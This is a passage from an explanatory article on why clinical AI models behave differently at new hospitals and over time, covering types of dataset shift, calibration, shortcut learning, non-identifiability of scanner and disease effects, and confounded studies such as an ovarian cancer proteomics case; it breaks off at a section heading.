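# Clinical AI at new hospitals and in later years: telling changes in data acquisition from disease

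## What a clinical model needs in order to work elsewhere and later

A clinical AI model takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a hospital record, and returns a score for how likely some disease or event is. Its developers fit it to past records from a limited number of hospitals. Other hospitals then use it on other patients, often years later and with different equipment. The scores may change because the disease or the scanner is different. Whether doctors can trust the model in the new setting depends largely on telling these two causes apart.

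In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial algorithm on 22,673 screening mammograms (breast X-ray examinations) from three makes of machine in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The algorithm scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged every score of 23 or more. With this cut-off, the software flagged 23.5% of examinations and caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machines, but flagged 5.0% and caught 65.7% on the Philips machines. A programme that had tested the software only on Siemens machines would have missed this difference.

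The women in the two groups were similar, with mean ages of 59.1 and 58.8. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, the average score was 6.4 on Philips machines and 16.6 on Siemens machines. Radiologists working without the AI found 33 of the 35 cancers in the Philips group, so most of the tumours were visible. The comparison is limited because it includes few cancers and each manufacturer's machines imaged different women. Blum and colleagues suspect that the algorithm's training data included too few Philips images, but they also mention image processing and breast positioning as possible causes.

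### Five ways in which two datasets can differ

A site is any source of records that share equipment and procedures, such as a hospital, a laboratory or a single scanner. Acquisition is everything involved in producing data from a patient, including the device and its settings, tissue staining, reconstruction software, file processing and the record system. The make of the machine is only a small part of this, so two hospitals with the same scanner can still be quite different sites. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) gathered the settings of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. The X-ray dose on Siemens systems ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard setting, and one centre used image processing found on no other Siemens system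 in the audit.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, proposed names for five kinds of difference between the data a model learns from and the data it later meets:

- Acquisition shift: the same patients would yield different data. A team trains on images from a research MRI scanner with a 3-tesla magnet, and hospitals run the model on ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners.
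- Population shift: the patients differ in age, sex, other illnesses or referral route, though not in the disease the model is meant to detect. Most of the training patients were old, and brains change in size and appearance with age.
- Prevalence shift: the share of patients with the disease changes, while sick and healthy patients look as they did before. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other hospitals.
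- Manifestation shift: the disease itself looks different. A new variant of a virus leaves other marks on the lungs, or a screening programme starts to catch tumours while they are small.
- Annotation shift: the rule or habit for assigning the disease label differs. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of patchy shadows on a chest X-ray that counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might count as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

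Domain drift is a general term for a change in the source of the data, between sites or over time, that changes a model's output without a matching change in the disease. "Distributional shift" and "data set shift" often mean much the same thing.

Real datasets seldom differ in just one of these ways. In the ovarian study, the average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56 years and the median tumour diameter from 49 to 70 millimetres, so the gap between 26% and 10% came with other differences. General machine-learning vocabulary also blurs the distinction that matters most here. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "conditional shift" both for a tumour that looks different because the scanner is different and for one that looks different because the patients are. Castro and colleagues separate the two by placing the patient's actual anatomy between the disease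 and the image. They call it manifestation shift when the disease alters the anatomy in a new way, and acquisition shift when the same anatomy produces a different image. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody observes the anatomy directly and the model receives only the image.

Diagnostic models were failing at new sites long before deep learning. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then had the same problem with data from three sites, which they attributed to differences in conditional probabilities, meaning how often a given disease goes with a given finding. About a decade later Alvan Feinstein argued that the idea of diagnosis by probability was fatally flawed, because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions of findings vary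 from place to place. After another decade Tim de Dombal, writing in the first issue of *Medical Decision Making*, doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program at one site that would work at others. Large surveys had by then shown how much both the prevalence and the presentation of disease vary. De Dombal also noticed that probabilities pooled from many sites worked much better at each contributing site than probabilities from a single other site, though not quite as well as the site's own. In today's terms, Feinstein's objections roughly concerned acquisition, prevalence and annotation, and de Dombal's concerned prevalence and manifestation.

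### Ranking, risk and threshold

Eight invented patients, three of whom have the disease, are enough to show the usual measures of performance. The model gives each patient a risk between 0 and 1, and the clinic flags everyone at 0.30 or above. The last column shows the same patients' scores from a second scanner, which halves every score.

| Patient | Disease | Risk, first scanner | Risk, second scanner |
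|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 2 | yes | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | no | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 6 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 7 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | no | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three diseased and five healthy patients make 15 pairs. The model ranks 14 of them correctly and gets one wrong, placing healthy patient 3 above diseased patient 4, so the AUC is 14/15, or 0.93.

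The score of 0.30 is the operating threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients above it, here three out of three, and specificity is the share of healthy patients below it, here four out of five. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the observed frequency of disease. On the first scanner the eight risks add up to 3.0 and three people are ill, so the model is right on average. (A fuller check would ask whether about 70% of the patients with a risk of 0.70 turn out to be ill, which takes far more than eight people.)

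The second scanner leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.93. But the risks now add up to only 1.5, although three patients are ill, and patient 4 has dropped below the threshold, which lowers sensitivity to two out of three. Anyone who looked only at the AUC would miss both changes. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

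Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Blum and colleagues instead chose their cut-off of 23 by maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject that method because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The Swiss figures are therefore stronger evidence that scores from different machines are not interchangeable than they are of how a well-run programme would perform.

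These results may also reflect a problem worse than rescaling. If the Philips machine had only shrunk every score, as the second scanner in the table does, a lower threshold would have fully corrected the problem. With a separate threshold for each machine, sensitivity on Philips rose to 77.1%, still below the 87.8% on Siemens. With only 35 cancers on Philips and 74 on Siemens, this gap doesn't prove that the model also ranked cases less accurately on Philips, but it is a reason to check.

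### What has to hold at the new hospital

A clinical model must meet several conditions to be useful at a new hospital, and meeting one does not guarantee the others. It must rank patients correctly at sites that contributed no training data. Its predicted risks must be calibrated there, and its threshold must produce no more flags than staff can handle. All of this must remain true in later years. The software must also run on the data it actually receives, and acting on its output must help patients.

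Models often rank patients less accurately in a new setting. In their 2023 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. About a third of that fall occurred because the new data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients, and similar patients are harder to rank. AUC can therefore be lower at a new site even if the model has no fault and the equipment is the same.

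A model that still ranks patients well at a new hospital may be poorly calibrated there. The same paper reports on a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was a respectable 0.77, but only about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. For a new hospital, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a doctor there could not have known whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.

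When a disease is rare, even a model that ranks patients well can give many false alerts for every true one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUC was 0.86. At the chosen threshold its sensitivity was 62% and its specificity 87.6%, and it gave six false alerts for every true one. Of 1,000 stays, 33 involve sepsis and the model flags about 20 of them, but it also flags about 120 of the other 967. In a hospital where only 1% of stays involved sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 20 false alerts for every true one. Whether six is too many depends on how much work an alert creates for staff and how much a missed case harms the patient. A threshold may also need resetting at a new site, as happened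 when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

A model's calibration can worsen over time even if it still ranks patients by risk about as well as before. The clearest example in the 2023 paper is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The data covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Surgery and aftercare had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients. Models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals also increasingly overestimated risk between 2003 and 2012, while their AUC stayed near 0.75.

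Published accuracy also leaves out patients whose data the software could not read. The Swiss study began with 28,016 mammograms. Blum and colleagues excluded 4,256 because one site's machine was incompatible with the algorithm until September 2023, and the algorithm could not process another 485 because of technical faults or missing images. All the results, including the sensitivity of 90.5%, therefore omit about one examination in six.

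Even a model that runs smoothly may change nothing for patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomised days at five English hospital trusts so that the AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue on some days and not on others. Across 93,326 X-rays, prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to scan patients sooner when reports arrived faster. The AI's findings were available on all days, so the trial tested only the prioritisation, not whether the findings themselves help.

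A model can also do harm while its statistics look fine. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will do badly regardless of treatment, and doctors therefore withhold treatment. The patient does badly, and the prediction is recorded as accurate.

### Disease or machine: one question in three forms

A clinical model can score well by detecting the disease or by detecting differences in how the data were acquired. In a hip fracture study discussed by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), a deep-learning model had an AUC of 0.78 on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals. When the researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner's make and model and the urgency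 of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the original performance seems to have come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no lasting connection to the disease. Scanner type can't explain the whole drop, though, because the researchers also matched on urgency, which partly reflects what the referring doctor already suspected.

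When a hospital's model suddenly flags more patients, the cause may be a change in the patients or a change in how the data were acquired. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed a widely used sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Besides facing an epidemic, the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group in the beds, and the researchers did not measure how many alerts were correct. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a breast-screening service where an AI suddenly recalled several times as many women as before, because a software upgrade had altered the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. The two increases would look much alike on a chart of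 daily flags. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes the general point that a change in image characteristics can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

When a single scan looks strange, the doctor wants to know whether the patient is unusually ill or the machine is of a type not represented in the model's training data. Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish this case from drift because it requires a different response. If the whole stream of data drifts, the model needs to be retrained or taken out of use. For an isolated outlier, the working assumption is that the model is still sound and has failed only on that input. The image file's header can help because it usually names the scanner and software version, although Mackenzie and colleagues found that each manufacturer stores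 the processing settings in a different place. Even when the header shows an unfamiliar machine, the patient may also be very ill.

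## Why scanner effects and disease effects can be impossible to separate

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help a developer tell whether scores changed because of the patients or the scanner. If every sick patient went through one scanner and every healthy patient through another, a million images would not separate the two effects any better than a hundred. Writing down what causes what when a hospital produces an image and a diagnosis shows why.

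### Causal diagrams of a medical image

Let X be the data a model receives, such as an image, Y the disease label and S the site. P(Y) is the share of patients with each label. P(X given Y) describes how images vary among patients who share a label, and P(Y given X) is the chance of disease given an image, which a diagnostic model is meant to estimate. Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes.

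Their diagrams join these letters with arrows from cause to effect, and the direction depends on where the label comes from. If the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, the disease affects the anatomy and the anatomy affects the image, so the arrows run Y → Z → X. Castro and colleagues call this task anticausal because the model predicts a cause from its effect. If a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the outline depends on the image, so the arrows run Z → X → Y and the task is causal. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether altering the image beforehand would change the label. It would change the outline but not the biopsy result. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

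Site then enters as one more arrow, and the name of the shift depends on where that arrow lands.

| Shift | Arrow from S lands on | What changes between sites | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Y | P(Y) | biopsy or similar |
| Manifestation | Z | P(Z given Y) | biopsy or similar |
| Acquisition | X | P(X given Z) | either |
| Population | Z | P(Z) | the image |
| Annotation | Y | P(Y given X) | the image |

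When labels come from biopsy, the probability of disease Y, anatomy Z and image X occurring together is P(Y) × P(Z given Y) × P(X given Z). A pure shift changes only one of these factors.

The remedy depends on the type of shift. If only the population changes and the label comes from the image, a well-fitted model remains valid at the new site, provided its training data included similar patients. If only prevalence changes and the new prevalence is known, reweighting corrects the predicted risks. For acquisition shift, developers usually align the images and standardise their brightness, or try more elaborate conversions. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the sites differ. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel part of the data.

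Selecting patients for a dataset can produce the same patterns. Excluding blurred images resembles acquisition shift, and including only hospitalized patients resembles prevalence shift. When selection depends on both the image and the disease, the two can become associated in the dataset even if they are unrelated among patients in general.

### Two definitions that often go wrong

In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays fixed. P(Y given X) must then change, unless the diagnosis is certain from the image. Suppose that at every hospital, a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of patients without it. At a hospital where 40% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients include 320 with the disease who have the shadow and 60 without the disease who have it, so 84% of patients with the shadow have the disease. At a hospital where 10%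 have the disease, the counts are 80 and 90, so 47% of patients with the shadow have the disease.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* defines prevalence shift differently, as a change in P(Y) while P(Y given X) stays the same. Under that definition, a model's predicted risks would need no correction when prevalence changes. Yet the paper recommends recalibration in this case, and its method for estimating the new prevalence assumes that P(X given Y) stays fixed, so the error seems limited to the definition. Dombrowski and colleagues give the standard definition.

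Both papers also count acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift, which is more debatable. Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y given X) does not. Acquisition shift fits this definition when a radiologist labels the image by looking at it, because a given image would get the same label whichever scanner produced it. It generally does not fit when the labels come from biopsies. In the earlier example of a scanner that halves every score, a score of 0.20 belonged to a healthy patient on the first scanner and to a diseased one on the second, so P(Y given X) had changed.

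A change of scanner could arguably be called covariate shift, in which P(Y given X) stays fixed while the images change. If every image reveals which scanner made it, images from the two scanners never coincide, and a single rule P(Y given X) can cover both. But a model trained on one scanner has seen no images from the other, so the fixed rule doesn't help it interpret them. Castro and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for population shift and use the machine-learning term "domain shift" for acquisition shift.

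### An AUC of 0.70 from recognising the hospital

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and 400 patients at hospital A and 100 at hospital B have the disease. A model has learned only to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a marker in the corner of the film. It predicts a risk of 0.40 for everyone at A and 0.10 for everyone at B.

The AUC is the success rate across all pairings of one of the 500 diseased patients with one of the 1,500 healthy ones, where a tie counts as half a success. Hospital A has 80% of the diseased patients (400 of 500) and 40% of the healthy ones (600 of 1,500).

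- In 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the pairs, the diseased patient is at A and the healthy one at B, and the model ranks them correctly.
- In 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 of the pairs, both are at the same hospital and their scores tie.
- In 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the pairs, the diseased patient is at B and the healthy one at A, and the model ranks them wrongly.

The pooled AUC is 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70. Within either hospital, all patients have the same predicted risk, so every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.50. The model is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals, since 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 0.40 are ill and 10% of those with a predicted risk of 0.10 are. Pooled cross-validation, which tests on held-out patients while every site also contributes training data, would reproduce these results, even though the marker would carry no information about disease at a third hospital.

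For any two sites, the AUC from this shortcut is 0.5 plus half the difference between the fraction of diseased patients who come from site A and the fraction of healthy patients who do. The shortcut can reach a much higher AUC on real datasets than in this example. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 27 of 103 cases were malignant at Emory University, 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University, and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. If someone pooled the Emory and iCAD cases, a program that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 0.96.

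Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, found this pattern in 5,814 three-dimensional X-ray scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. They trained a neural network to tell mutant mice from normal ones, and its AUC on held-out mice was 0.927. The AUC was 0.729 on test mice from nine studies that had supplied both mutants and normal mice, and 0.992 on the remaining test mice, where the study alone determined the label. A classifier that received only the name of the study had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network.

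Equal scores don't prove that the network used the study each mouse came from, because a network that recognised mutant skulls could have scored the same. Its mistakes are stronger evidence that it did. It labelled 68% of normal mice as mutant in studies that also had mutants, but only 4% in studies without them. The network gave most of these false alarms a probability above 0.99, so moving the threshold would not have helped.

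Schuler and Schuler also trained a network to identify which of 16 mutations a mouse had. It made 20 errors on the test mice, and in 18 of them it confused mutations from the same study and the same strain of mouse. Random errors would have produced about two such confusions. Many of the errors were between related genes, as they might be if the network had learned the biology. But research groups tend to study related genes together, so a network that recognised only the study and strain would make the same mistakes.

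### A rise in alerts with two explanations

The ambiguity also arises at a single hospital over time, when nobody yet knows which of the new patients are ill. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 2% of patients have the disease. The share of patients it flags is

sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) = 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067, or 6.7%.

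Suppose the share of scans that the model flags rises to 10% one month. If the model still has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the prevalence p must satisfy 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.10, which gives p = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. If the prevalence is still 2% and the sensitivity is still 90%, false alarms must account for the rise. Then 0.98 × (1 − specificity) = 0.10 − 0.018, so the specificity has fallen to 91.6%.

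| Per 1,000 patients | Before | More disease | Lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 59 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 53 | 18 |
| False alerts | 49 | 47 | 82 |
| All alerts | 67 | 100 | 100 |

The equation has two unknowns, so the flag rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A mixture of the two changes fits equally well, such as a prevalence of 4% with a specificity of 93.3%. The flag rate can still rule out some explanations. Better sensitivity could not have caused this rise, because catching all 20 sick patients would bring the number of flagged patients only to 69. The flag rate can also stay steady while both prevalence and specificity change. If prevalence fell to 1% and specificity to 94.1%, the model would still flag 6.7% of patients.

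A hospital that misidentified the cause could harm patients. Raising the alert threshold makes sense if a software update has produced extra false alarms, but during an outbreak it would cause the model to miss sick patients.

### When no analysis of the data can decide

In statistics, a property is identifiable if any two models that predict exactly the same data must also give that property the same value. One pair of models that predict the same data but give the property different values is enough to show that it is not identifiable.

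Suppose every patient with a lung disease was scanned on scanner 1 and every healthy patient on scanner 2, and the average lung brightness was 60 in the sick group and 50 in the healthy group. The disease could add 10 units and the scanner nothing, the scanner could add 10 and the disease nothing, or scanner 1 could add 15 while the disease subtracts 5. If b is the effect of the disease and c is the effect of using scanner 1 rather than scanner 2, we can infer only that b + c = 10. More patients scanned the same way would make the estimate of this sum more precise but would not help separate b from c.

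A neural network that uses the whole image has the same problem as a comparison of average brightness. Any difference between the two groups of images might come from the disease or the scanner, and the training data contain no example of one without the other. Correcting for the scanner doesn't help either. Bringing both scanners to the same average brightness removes all 10 units, including any part that came from the disease. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* makes this point about gene-activity measurements, where laboratories process samples in batches.

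That work also shows that a trivial difference in handling can produce false differences between groups. Several laboratories measured the same RNA samples, and two centres washed the male and female samples separately. Those two reported many more genes that supposedly differed between the sexes than the centres that had not done this. Because the RNA was the same everywhere, biology could not explain the excess. *Advancing atmospheric solids analysis probe mass spectrometry applications* describes clinical studies in which batch and disease coincided perfectly. Their models reached high accuracy, but researchers later abandoned the data as useless.

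Complete separation is the extreme case. Two of the 449 masses in the iCAD dataset are benign, so one can in principle compare benign and malignant masses within it, but the comparison would depend on two patients.

Even a good mix of sick and healthy patients at both hospitals may not be enough to separate scanner effects from disease effects if nobody observes the disease directly. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of two hospitals, here called North and South. A model flags patients who may have sepsis, and the outcome is death within 30 days. Of the flagged patients, 67.6% die at North and 77.3% at South. Two explanations fit these figures.

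In the "different patients" account, sepsis affects 30% of patients at North and 70% at South. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others die, and the flag is wrong for 10% of each group. Out of 1,000 patients at North, the model flags 270 with sepsis and 70 without. Of these 340, 216 + 14 = 230 die, which is the observed 67.6%. Out of 1,000 at South, it flags 630 with sepsis and 30 without. Of these 660, 504 + 6 = 510 die, which is the observed 77.3%.

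In the "different care" account, the flag is never wrong. Sepsis affects 34% of patients at North and 66% at South, and a patient with sepsis is more likely to die at South. Both accounts predict the same numbers of flagged and unflagged patients who live and die at each hospital. But moving a septic patient from North to South raises the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points in this account and does not change it in the other. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap in death rates, but no number of patients would be enough to determine which account is true.

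Equal death rates would not prove that the disease behaves the same at both hospitals, because differences can cancel each other out. Shahin and colleagues point out that exact cancellation would be an unusual coincidence. Near-cancellation, which leaves a gap too small to notice, is more plausible.

Hospital records add another difficulty because acquisition includes a doctor's decision to order a test. A lactate result exists only if someone suspected trouble and drew blood. Analysts often enter a code such as −1 for patients without a result, so the lactate column also records the doctor's suspicion. The column's predictive value can then come from both lactate itself and the decision to test. Shahin and colleagues prove that these two contributions cannot be separated using the records when the decision depends on the patient's lactate level, because the levels of untested patients are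 unknown.

### What extra information can settle

The most direct remedy is to have both sick and healthy patients at each site. In the brightness example, suppose some healthy patients also go through scanner 1 and average 57. The disease then accounts for 3 units (60 against 57) and the site for 7 (57 against 50). This assumes that the site adds the same amount to sick and healthy lungs. A few sick patients on scanner 2 would test the assumption, because they should average 53 if it holds. *Empirical Bayes accomodation of batch-effects in microarray data* likewise states that the usual adjustments for genetic data work only if every biological group appears in every batch.

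Comparing patients within a site removes the differences between sites, but others may remain, such as when a hospital uses a portable machine for its sickest patients. Schuler and Schuler controlled for some such differences in a set of 924 mice by matching mutants and normal mice on study, strain, life stage and sex. After retraining, the average AUC within matched groups was between 0.77 and 0.79, so the mutants and normal mice still differed in some way. That difference could still reflect scanning sessions, which nobody had recorded. When they held out each study in turn, the average AUC was only 0.63 to 0.65. The drop doesn't necessarily mean there was a scanner effect, because different mutations can change the skull in different ways.

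Paired rescans, in which the same people go through both scanners, measure the scanner's effect directly. In studies with travelling volunteers, for example, anatomy stays the same and only P(X given Z) differs. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, regard this as the strongest design because it controls even for unmeasured differences between people. If people's condition can change between scans, researchers should randomise the order or record the condition. Laboratories can do something similar by including identical reference samples in every batch. However, rescans of healthy volunteers don't show whether the scanner affects images of diseased tissue in the same way, and no rescan can show whether the disease itself looks different at a new hospital.

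Confirmed diagnoses from the new site show whether the model works there. In the example of rising alerts, doctors could follow up 100 flagged patients. Assuming sensitivity had not changed, about 53 would be ill if disease had become more common, and about 18 if specificity had fallen. If the hospital also had diagnoses for unflagged patients, it could estimate sensitivity, specificity and calibration without knowing what had changed. But diagnoses alone don't explain a failure. A specificity of 91.6% might result from new software or from patients with more harmless abnormalities. The diagnoses also need to follow the same rules as before, or annotation shift will distort the comparison.

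A well-supported assumption can sometimes replace missing data. If a regional survey shows that prevalence is still 2%, and sensitivity has not changed, the specificity must be 91.6%. If the hospital knows that its equipment, software and mix of patients have not changed, the rise points to more disease. Algorithms designed to identify the type of shift from unlabelled images also depend on such assumptions.

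In the sepsis example, it would help to know how often the flag is wrong. Suppose its error rate is the same at both hospitals and for patients with and without sepsis. Equal consequences of sepsis could then produce a gap of 9.6 points only if the error rate were at least about 6.3%, so a validation study that found a rate of 2% would count strongly against the "different patients" account. Shahin and colleagues also prove that two imperfect tests can settle the question if every patient has both, their errors are independent and equally common at the two hospitals, and the share of patients with sepsis differs between the hospitals. The hospital data cannot confirm all these conditions, but the conditions mostly concern how the tests behave, which laboratories can study separately.

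### The patients are a third source of difference

In the brightness example, the site accounted for 7 units, but the scanner may not explain all of them because sites can also differ in their patients. Suppose rescans show that scanner 1 adds only 4 units. The other 3 must come from something else, perhaps because the patients at that site are older and age makes the lungs look brighter. A researcher with the rescans and the original data, in which all the sick patients were on scanner 1, could subtract 4 from 10 to get 6. The researcher might then credit all 6 units to the disease, even though 3 of them come from age.

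The formal scheme can also blur the line between population shift and manifestation shift. Castro and colleagues define population shift for labels that come from the image. With biopsy labels, an older group of patients changes P(Z given Y), which is also the definition of manifestation shift. One way to separate the two is to add a variable A for age, sex, other illnesses and referral route. Population shift then changes the distribution of A (who the patients are), while manifestation shift changes P(Z given Y and A) (how the disease looks in patients of the same kind). This distinction can't be made unless A has been recorded.

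This problem is common in brain-scan research. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), "site" covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. The dataset has no repeat scans, so the researchers could adjust only for the personal characteristics on record. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports that scanner identity influenced predictions more than any other background variable, but warns that this may partly reflect who attends each site. Patients and images can also change together in clinical use. When *The silent trial* tested a kidney-ultrasound model on new patients, the children were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different.

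In the mouse study, Schuler and Schuler could clearly tie only one difference between sources to the errors, and it was biological. Their network classified every normal mouse as mutant if it came from a study with mutants and belonged to C57BL/6J, a common laboratory strain, or to a strain derived from it. Almost all mice of these strains in the training data came from studies with mutants. The database did not record the scanner, so nobody can say whether scanners contributed too, but it would have been a mistake to blame them for the whole problem.

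Adjusting for age or similar traits works only where the centres overlap. Suppose one centre scanned adolescents and adults while another scanned adults and elderly people. Common harmonisation methods fit a trend with age, usually a straight line, and extend it to ages that one centre never scanned. Bridgeford and colleagues show in simulations that this can overcorrect, so that the centre that had higher values before the adjustment has lower values after it. Their method would compare only the adults, and would return no answer if the centres had no ages in common. Across 27 brain-imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people, older methods produced confident conclusions in cases where theirs classed the data as inadequate. Their method can also go wrong if the centres differ in an important trait that nobody measured.

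A model also should not necessarily ignore differences between patients. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two datasets in which a disease is more common in one group than in another. In one, older people have more Alzheimer's disease, and a model should use signs of age because the link will persist in practice. In the other, skin cancer appears more common in one racial group because access to dermatology clinics is unequal, and a model that learned this link would misjudge risks wherever access was fairer. The two datasets can have the same statistical pattern, so developers cannot tell which link to keep without knowing how patients came to be included. A method that removes everything associated with a hospital does not distinguish between the two kinds of link. If one hospital's patients are older, it may remove useful signs of age along with the scanner's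 effects.

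## Published findings that turned out to be acquisition differences

Several published medical tests have looked nearly perfect partly because laboratories or hospitals handled the data of sick and healthy people differently. Researchers usually discovered this by re-analysing the same data or rebuilding the models. In five well-known cases, the difference was in the order of blood samples, the hospital that took an X-ray, the source of the images, the preparation of tissue slides and the software that processed DNA counts.

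### Run order in a blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002 Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that patterns of proteins in blood could reveal ovarian cancer. They used a mass spectrometer, which separates the molecules in a sample by their mass-to-charge ratio (m/z) and records a signal at each value. A later review, *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, puts the reported sensitivity and specificity at about 100%, even for early-stage cancer.

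The group belonged to a joint programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration, which put its measurements online and later added two more ovarian data sets. Two other teams independently found signs that much of the pattern came from how the laboratory had run the samples. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) review this evidence and answer the group's objections in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*.

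One check used signals that should contain almost no information about cancer. In the third dataset, the signals at m/z 2.79 and 245.2 were enough to separate every cancer sample from every healthy one. Measurements at such low values are unstable, and 2.79 is too light even for a single amino acid. This separation suggests that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently, which would probably affect the rest of the spectrum too.

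A separate team had picked 18 m/z values that distinguished cancer in the second dataset, and the result seemed to replicate when the same values separated the third dataset perfectly. Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random did nearly as well. At 13 of the original 18, a high signal went with cancer in one dataset and with health in the other. The m/z scales were also wrong by about 3.9% in the second dataset and 2.5% in the third, so a given value did not refer to the same molecules in both.

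The clearest confounding was in later data from a more precise instrument. The laboratory had run all the healthy women's samples before any of the cancer samples, and the machine broke down during the work. One peak was high in the healthy samples and in the first half of the cancer samples, but not in the second half. Unlike cancer, a fault partway through the cancer samples explains that pattern.

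Petricoin's group replied that it had mixed cancer and healthy samples at random in the third dataset, and that the signals at low m/z might reflect real but poorly understood biology. By December 2004, however, the group had stated on its website that those samples "were *not* randomized", so that it could evaluate its robotic equipment. The group also answered that it had planned the run order of the later data and had never claimed to randomise it, but a planned order can still coincide with disease status. Baggerly and colleagues called the low-m/z result indeterminate and blamed the design of the experiments, not the technology. They did not conclude that blood contains no sign of ovarian cancer.

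### Hospitals with unequal shares of pneumonia

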